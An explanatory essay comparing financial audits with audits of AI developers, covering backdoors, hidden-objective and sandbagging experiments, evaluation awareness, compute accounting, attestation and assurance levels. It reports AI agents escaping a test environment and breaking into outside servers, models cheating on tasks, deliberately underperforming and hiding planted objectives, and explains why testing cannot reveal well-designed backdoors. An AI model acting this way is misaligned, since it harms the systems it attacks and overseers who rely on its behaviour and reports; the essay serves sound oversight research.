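An AI developer's executives have much the same power over their company's models and test results as WorldCom's finance chief had over its ledger. METR's published work does not show that any developer has used this power to deceive an evaluator. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the financial auditor's three tests for management override.

**Choosing which version the evaluator examines.** A developer can steer an evaluator toward a favorable version of its model, much as a company can steer its auditor toward a well-stocked warehouse. But the auditor can ask for a list of warehouses and visit any of them, and the goods inside either exist or do not, whereas a developer may have many versions of one model, all of them genuine. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security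 tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were running without the safeguards in the public versions, as is normal for such tests. An evaluator who had examined only the public versions might have correctly concluded that they were safer. The evaluator has to decide which version the developer's claim is about before choosing which one to test.

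**Changing the model afterwards.** A company might sell goods in December and take them back in January. Auditors look for such reversals in the weeks before they sign the opinion, but the December 31 balance they are checking stays fixed. An AI developer, however, may change its model, or the software around it, at any time and for good reasons. Staff from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Their findings describe the system as it was on or before July 21, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but that METR has not verified this. If a system has changed since it was audited, the findings can make it look better or worse than it now is.

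An AI developer can leave systems undisclosed, much as a company can keep a bank loan or a partnership like Enron's Chewco off its books. In both financial cases, someone outside the company has a record of the money and wants it back. For a model used only inside the developer, there may be no such outsider, except perhaps whoever supplies the computing power.

Even an honest developer may struggle to give an evaluator complete records. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents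 as serious. Anthropic itself reported the mistake, but METR could not have known from the original list that anything was missing.

**Selecting results.** A developer can run many tests and publish only the reassuring ones, much as a company can make its profit look better by choosing the favorable end of every estimate. Accounting rules at least specify what a company must report and how to calculate it, so an auditor can tell when a required figure is missing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. METR's estimates of Anthropic's index scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions. METR published the range, but someone who wanted a particular answer could have chosen one figure from it and defended that figure.

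### Leaders, insiders and the model itself

As in a financial audit, deception is hardest to detect when the company's leaders are behind it, and they may also control whether the evaluator can return. But training a large model takes many people, and some may object, as several of WorldCom's accountants did. Private interviews with staff are therefore useful, provided the leaders do not choose who is interviewed.

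A single dishonest employee is a different problem. If an engineer secretly trained a model to favor a foreign government, the developer's leaders would want to know, so they have good reason to help the evaluator. Ordinary internal controls also help. A company can require a second person to approve changes to the training data and keep a log of who made them, much as it would stop the employee who holds the supply room key from also keeping the inventory records. In its August report, Anthropic assesses "deliberately engineered misalignment" separately from problems that arise by accident, and considers the risk low.

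A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intends this. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*. Financial auditing has no good counterpart, because inventory does not change when an auditor inspects it. An AI auditor could reach the wrong conclusion even if the developer handed over complete and truthful records. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to score well on safety tests.

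A model could underperform on purpose even if the developer's managers are honest and give evaluators full access, so evaluators also study the model's reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to read the model's written reasoning. METR reported that this helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating on tasks. The method depends on the model writing down what actually leads it to act.

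### Why more tests cannot close the gap

If an evaluator gives a model 10,000 tasks and it behaves well on all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would misbehave on no more than about 3.0 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, of similar tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for the sample of invoices.

Now suppose the model has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of 128 bits, each either 0 or 1, it is one of 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if each of the 10,000 tests tried a different string, the chance of hitting the right one would be:

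10,000 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 in 10^35

Testing faster would not help, because an evaluator who had run a trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a billion of finding the trigger.

These two results are consistent because the 0.03% limit applies only to tasks like the ones the evaluator tried, where the true failure rate may be zero. A person who knows the trigger can choose inputs that set off the hidden behavior every time. Testing a larger sample of the same kinds of tasks does not help reveal that behavior, just as checking more invoices does not help an auditor detect perfect forgeries.

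Some hidden behaviors are easier to find. A trigger might be a date, a company's name or a common phrase, which an evaluator could guess. If the model behaves badly whenever its input doesn't look like a test, the evaluator can make the tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use. The calculation shows that good test results cannot rule out a backdoor deliberately designed to be hard to find.

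### The backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that in some cases an evaluator has no practical way to find a backdoor other than guessing. In the paper's scenario, someone hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The company secretly plants a backdoor that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

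They proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier. An evaluator with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that the evaluator has realistic computing power and that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and much of the internet depends on it.

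The second result is that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient detection method, even when the evaluator has white-box access and can inspect the whole model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple models whose makers set part of the network at random before training. The proof also assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve and that the dishonest trainer controls the random choices.

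The theorem is therefore strongest against an evaluator who can only query the model. It does not establish that large language models trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor from someone who examines their weights. It shows what a capable and dishonest trainer could do, but is not evidence that anyone has done it. Inspecting the finished model may not be enough, so an auditor should find out who controlled the training and its random choices.

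*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding out whether there is one. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the user wants the answer for 7, which might be the trigger. To avoid sending 7 to the model, the user picks a random number, say 52, and asks about 59 (7 + 52) and 52 instead. The answers should be 177 and 156, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7.

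This works if the model is right about nearly all inputs, since two random-looking questions are then unlikely to include one it gets wrong. The user must also know something about the form of the correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for cases where it is close to a linear function, as here, or to a polynomial or a combination of a few simple waves. Nobody knows a formula of this kind for a good answer to a medical question or for a safe piece of software. The defense is therefore far from protecting chatbot users, but it shows that an auditor might sometimes ask a developer to neutralize a risk that neither can detect.

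### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers have tested how well auditors find hidden behavior by planting some in a model and asking others to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents describing odd features that automated graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to aim for high scores from such graders, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and not to admit what it was doing.

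Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and prompting it in ways that exposed the objective.

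This is encouraging for auditors who have deep access, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their results do not show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents about the graders' supposed preferences. These were a strong clue for anyone who searched the data, and a dishonest developer would be less likely to hand them over. The teams also had good reason to suspect there was something to find, whereas most financial auditors examine companies where there is no fraud.

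Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are cheaper and can repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same kind of task. It identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. Repetition helped because the agent explored different ideas each time, whereas a financial auditor would learn little from reading more receipts forged from the same template.

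*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) describes a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. None of the models discloses its behavior when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. It did better on models trained on documents than on models trained on examples of the behavior. Additional training against disclosing the behavior also made it harder to find.

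Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the model, especially ones that used a second AI to write many varied prompts. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the team limited to questions failed. The human teams with deeper access also had the training data, which may explain the difference. The agent may also have been bad at using the more technical tools, since some that worked well alone did not improve its results, and access to a model's weights helps an auditor less if the auditor cannot interpret them.

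The least encouraging results come from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability in certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. Further training restored those models' full abilities, even with a single correct example of the task. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could still apply the extra training to every model, without deciding which ones to suspect. The evaluator would need the developer's permission to train the model as well as question it.

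## Evidence and auditors that an AI developer does not control

No outsider keeps a record of what an AI model can do in the way that a bank keeps a record of a customer's money. But a developer rents computers, uses electricity, serves customers and employs people, which all leave evidence that its executives do not fully control. An auditor can use each piece of evidence to check part of what the developer claims.

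### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent chips in data centers owned by a cloud provider, which meters their use so that it can bill by the hour. An auditor could therefore write to the provider, as a financial auditor writes to a bank, and ask how many chips the developer used and for how long. The auditor might learn of computing power that the developer had not mentioned, but would not learn what it was used for, because the provider charges the same for an hour of safety testing as for an hour of training a dangerous model.

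This is the most ready of the candidates because the billing records already exist. The developer would have to authorize the provider to answer the auditor, and the auditor would have to know which providers to ask.

The cloud provider may also have a stake in the audit's outcome. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent chips to it, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. Financial auditors look for unbiased sources, and a major shareholder is not one. But a large cloud provider is very different from Wirecard's trustees, which were small firms that depended on the managers they were vouching for. To hide a developer's usage, the provider would have to falsify bills that its own auditor uses to check its revenue. An AI auditor could reasonably rely on such a provider for records of chip-hours, but should give little weight to its opinion of the developer's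 safety.

Some developers, including Google, own their data centers. The best outside record may then be the electricity company's meter, which gives only a rough idea of how busy the chips were.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, an auditor measures how much computing power a developer used and checks what share of it the declared uses account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if this share is high enough, the developer cannot have carried out a large undeclared project on the measured computers.

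For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the declared runs account for 6.9 million chip-hours, 300,000 are missing, or 4.2% of the total. Repairs and crashed jobs may explain some of the gap. But an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, 300,000 chip-hours provide about 4.3 × 10^23 calculations, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

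That is still far too little to train one of today's largest models from scratch. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and this whole cluster would need almost ten months to do that many. In a cluster of a million chips, however, the same 4.2% gap would allow nearly half that many calculations in a month. The auditor should therefore set the limit as an amount of computing rather than as a percentage.

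Compute accounting is almost useless for detecting small jobs. A developer can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on selected examples). A fine-tuning job that uses 64 chips for ten hours takes 640 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the month's total, and more than 460 such jobs would fit in the gap. Even if the auditor reduced the gap to 1,000 chip-hours, the job would not stand out.

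A dishonest developer could also hide another 630,000 chip-hours by overstating each declared run by 10%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that declared and actual figures may also differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 calculations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. The remedy it describes is to rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. The auditor should choose those parts, as a financial auditor chooses which invoices to check.

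The same work estimated in June 2025 that compute accounting could be ready in less than a year, but rated its feasibility as only medium. Power meters might eventually help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a meter outside the operator's control could detect most large training runs, even when the operator tried to hide them.

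### Proof that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, to detect small changes to a model. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the auditor records the hash of the model they test, they can later check whether another copy is identical.

Auditors must also know which copy of a model is answering customers, and they can't rely on the developer's word. Some processors contain a secret key and can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, a process called attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for their work. With these receipts, a developer could prove that the model it was running for customers had passed a particular evaluation. To fake a receipt, someone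 would have to extract a chip's key or control the service that checks the signatures.

Google tried part of this technology in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a sealed computing environment, which hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

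MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists the pilot's weaknesses. The model ran on a single chip, and the evaluators could not inspect all of the code. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation. Financial auditors would object to a similar arrangement for a bank's reply, because they may not rely on a messaging platform whose safeguards the client can override. The pilot was also designed to keep secrets rather than to show that customers were using the model the evaluators had tested.

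Even perfect proof of a model's identity would not show whether the model was safe. The hash also changes after a harmless repair, and it does not cover the instructions and filters around the model unless the auditor includes them. An auditor would need a rule for deciding which changes require new tests.

### Tamper-evident logs

A developer could use the same kind of code to protect its test records. Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. The developer could still hide the change by rebuilding the log from that point on. But if it sends the latest hash to the auditor every day, a rebuilt log will not match the hashes the auditor already holds.

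A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the log since the auditor received the hash, but not that the entries were true or the log was complete. If an engineer runs a test 20 times and records only the best result, the hash will still match. The protection is stronger if the testing software automatically makes an entry that includes the pass mark before each run, so that no one can choose the mark after seeing the score.

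The mathematics is decades old, and web browsers already use similar logs to detect forged website certificates. AI developers have been slower to adopt it. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding pitch for one person's project to record pass marks in advance, says the field has no widely adopted tool that outsiders can verify.

### Inspections without notice

WorldCom's managers moved false assets after seeing Andersen's audit plan. An AI auditor who arrived without notice could choose a server and compare its model's hash with the one on file, or ask for all the test records from a randomly chosen week. A developer can delete files more easily than a company can move warehouse stock, so surprise works best when the auditor already holds the hashes of the developer's log.

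An inspector could also ask for versions of a model that the developer saved during training, since the finished model alone doesn't show how its behavior changed. According to MINT Research, the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that a model might start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before the final version. Apollo tested saved versions of an OpenAI model after giving them further training. In one scenario, a late version sided with an automated grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

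So far, outside investigators have visited AI developers by arrangement. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said they took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. MINT Research reports that they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, although OpenAI itself disclosed that training had reinforced complex cheating.

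The incident also left evidence outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face controlled the servers that the agents attacked. A victim's records are valuable, but they exist only after something has gone wrong.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission access to a model's weights and the computers that run it, as well as every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

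### What staff can tell an auditor

Employees can help an auditor check completeness, which is the hardest thing to check. An engineer may know about an undeclared model or a test left out of the report. Employees can also be mistaken or bear grudges, so an auditor should treat what they say as a lead and look for records to support it. Managers can spoil this evidence by punishing employees who speak freely.

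A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the limits can be. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from October 9, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

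The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

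Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed. A company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets, even if they mean well. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, and METR may not notice what they leave out.

Financial auditing suggests a partial remedy. A company signs a letter authorizing its bank to answer an auditor's questions. Before an evaluation begins, an AI developer could sign a similar letter authorizing its staff to answer the evaluator's questions, except on a few listed subjects. The evaluator would then know about the restrictions and could report them.

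Whistleblower laws offer some protection, though they were not written mainly for employees talking to auditors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They may report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but the law does not list private evaluators such as METR. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, bars private lawsuits. Illinois will require confidential reporting channels and protect employees who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

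### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Outside evidence is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have called for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

A contract could guarantee an evaluator several years of access, whatever the evaluator reports. The developer could also agree to announce if access ends early and explain why. Listed US companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the departing auditor, so investors at least know when to ask questions.

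The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prohibit paying for a favorable result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Andersen's fees from Enron did not depend on a favorable opinion either, but Andersen had good reason to want to keep Enron as a client.

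AVERI avoids some of this pressure by refusing cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. A small nonprofit may be able to do this, but somebody would have to pay for annual audits of every large developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund that developers would pay into. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund, which would still give them influence over the money. A compulsory fee collected by a public body, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be safer.

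Pooling the money also does not settle who picks the auditor. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. A similar arrangement has worked in pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment in 2013 on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

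The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than the danger of an AI model. The approach would be harder to use for AI while so few organizations can do the audits, since several may have ties to the same developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers.

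### AEF-1 and the missing inspector

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The standard covers independence, access and transparency, and METR's staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The forum is a network of independent evaluation groups, and the research lab Transluce hosted its launch event (Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*).

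A shared standard makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, because the developer cannot find a more obliging one if all evaluators insist on the same minimum. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators wrote it for themselves, much as US accountants wrote their own audit standards before Enron. It also covers evaluations, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has not yet agreed on any for AI safety.

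A standard is also more useful if somebody checks auditors' work. A public inspector with the PCAOB's powers could read an AI auditor's files and check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Such an inspector could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment and said publicly whether METR's estimate was reasonable, without revealing secrets. The prospect of inspection might also make AI auditors more willing to report problems, as it seems to have done for foreign audit firms. The inspector would need staff who could understand the evidence, and would have to compete with developers and auditors to hire them.

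### What the law requires

Illinois is the only US state that requires an outside audit. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that they need not have an audit. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but it was removed in later negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

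| Rules | Outside checks | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Banned if material |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Banned if material |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Banned if material |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Separate AI Act fines for misleading the Commission |

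The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, and must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing its risks adequately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving this job to internal auditors who report to the board. Cynthia Cooper's team at WorldCom shows both the value of internal auditors and the danger of having them report to the finance chief.

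The Illinois ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and how well it follows its published safety plan. It would probably cover lies to an auditor, because it is not limited to public statements. It also covers misleading statements, but excludes those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" when its estimate was just under two could probably rely on that exception. As with the US ban on misleading a financial auditor, no one can enforce the law until someone discovers the deception.

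The Illinois auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including full versions of anything the developer has published with redactions. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer then publishes the report with its own redactions, which it must describe and justify. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Illinois therefore has no state inspector to check the auditor's work.

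### Cost, secrecy and security

Developers object that audits are slow and expensive. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss several releases. They argue that tests of a model go out of date quickly, while a company's security systems and decision-making rules change more slowly. An auditor could therefore examine the systems and rules once a year and use automated logs to check the models more often. The Illinois requirement applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $5 million audit would cost them less than 1% of revenue. Sealing the computing environment, as in Google's pilot, should add little to the cost. According to MINT Research, the pilot's technical report cites earlier Nvidia measurements showing less than 5% extra computing, and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements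 and code review. Those costs should fall once companies can reuse the agreements.

The objection about secrecy is more serious, because a rival could profit from learning how a developer trains its models. Financial auditors also see trade secrets, and their clients rely on contracts and professional rules to protect that information. Illinois lets developers go further by making auditors work on the company's premises and barring them from copying documents, keeping them or even taking notes. Financial auditors must keep their working papers, but an AI auditor under these restrictions could leave with nothing for an investigator to check. As a compromise, a public body could store the AI auditor's working papers and keep them sealed unless there is an investigation.

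Developers also worry about theft, since each outsider with access to a model's weights is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defense think tank RUSI with support from Google, describes these risks and possible controls. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long that access lasts, and using a "clean room" where auditors can study sensitive material but not remove it.

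Such controls answer much of the objection, because an auditor rarely needs its own copy of the weights. But an auditor in a clean room sees only what the developer's computers display, so tighter security can give the developer more control over the evidence. The auditor could bring a hash recorded earlier, choose which files to inspect without giving notice, and compare them with the cloud provider's bill. A dishonest developer would then have to falsify several records consistently, including at least one that belongs to someone else.

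## What an AI auditor's opinion can state

Financial auditors choose from a few standard opinions, and an experienced reader knows roughly how much work each one requires. AI auditors have no standard opinions yet. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

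### The four levels

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
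| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain.

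An AAL-1 auditor tests for dangerous abilities and otherwise mostly believes what the developer says. Such an audit can find abilities that show up in standard tests, or obvious gaps between the developer's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, models the developer has not disclosed, and anything the developer conceals. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This corresponds to the "nothing has come to our attention" wording of limited assurance in accounting.

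At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests, check that customers are using the same model the auditor examined, and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice. This can detect carelessness, policies that nobody follows, and selective reporting of good results. The auditor can still miss problems in anything they did not sample, as well as undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

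An AAL-3 auditor monitors the developer for years and should detect most concealment, including large secret training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. People who tampered with the monitoring system could still deceive the auditor. Someone other than the developer pays the auditor, and an oversight body receives the full report.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the developer will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement on AI safety between the US and China, in which neither side would take the other's word. Several independent teams would inspect sites without notice, destroy some chips to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers, but a completely new method of cheating might still work.

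The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the developer, for example if the public model is well controlled but one customer has a version with fewer safeguards. A model that seems harmless alone may also become dangerous when engineers connect it to other software. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (models within about a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

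### Whether anyone has done an AAL-2 audit

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit declared as AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues expected that level to be achievable by mid-year. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations AI companies already use.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic went further than AAL-1 in some ways, because it took 11 weeks and used a lot of confidential data. But METR relied mostly on Anthropic's own records, and an AAL-2 auditor would have needed more direct evidence.

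On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, plans some pilot audits, but Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to become an auditor itself.

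Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different scrutiny. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. A developer could apparently satisfy the accord with a few weeks of testing at AAL-1.

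### What "moderate assurance" leaves out

In a financial audit, reasonable assurance covers fraud as well as error. An AAL-2 auditor, who gives "moderate assurance" about an AI model, assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 opinion therefore gives less assurance about deception than an ordinary opinion on a company's accounts.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to delete the logs of 40 tests in which a model broke into a simulated network. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the remaining tests, gets the same results as the developer, and gives a favorable opinion. If someone later discovers the deletion, the auditor can reply that the opinion assumed the developer was honest. A financial auditor can't use that defense, and may have to show that they tested properly for management override.

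Financial and AAL-2 auditors may differ less in how much deception they catch than in what they promise. Financial auditors must look for large frauds but expose few of them. An AAL-2 auditor has no duty to look for deception but might still catch a clumsy lie, since repeating a test can reveal an invented score. But the financial auditor's duty affects which tests they choose and whom they believe.

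A reader who knows accounting will probably place "moderate assurance" between limited and reasonable assurance. That may be fair for unintentional errors, but only AAL-3 and AAL-4 seriously address fraud. "Moderate assurance, excluding deception" would be a clumsier but more accurate name.

Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, or for AVERI, which promotes audits. A scale that starts with a few weeks of testing lets evaluators describe much of their existing work as auditing. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification for AI agents, and employees of leading AI companies. These interests are a reason to examine the scale carefully, although Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

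### When a client withholds evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to do when they cannot get the evidence they need. Under the *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the choice of opinion depends on what is wrong and how much of the accounts it could affect.

| | Material but limited in effect | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
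| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a particular matter. An adverse opinion states that the accounts are not fairly presented, and a disclaimer states that the auditor has no opinion. A problem with a single item can be pervasive if the item is large enough, as Wirecard's missing cash was.

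Suppose a company refuses to let its auditor write to the bank that supposedly holds its €100 million. The auditor must ask management to reconsider and, if it still refuses, tell the board. The auditor also looks for other evidence, such as the balance on the bank's secure website. If that evidence is good enough, the refusal does not count as a scope limitation.

If the auditor can't get the evidence another way, they consider how wrong the accounts could be. If €100 million of a company's €300 million in assets is in doubt, the possible effect is probably pervasive, so the auditor must withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion if withdrawal is impractical or illegal. If the company had stopped the auditor only from counting €6 million of goods in one warehouse, a qualified opinion might be enough. The PCAOB is stricter and says US auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when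 a client significantly limits their work.

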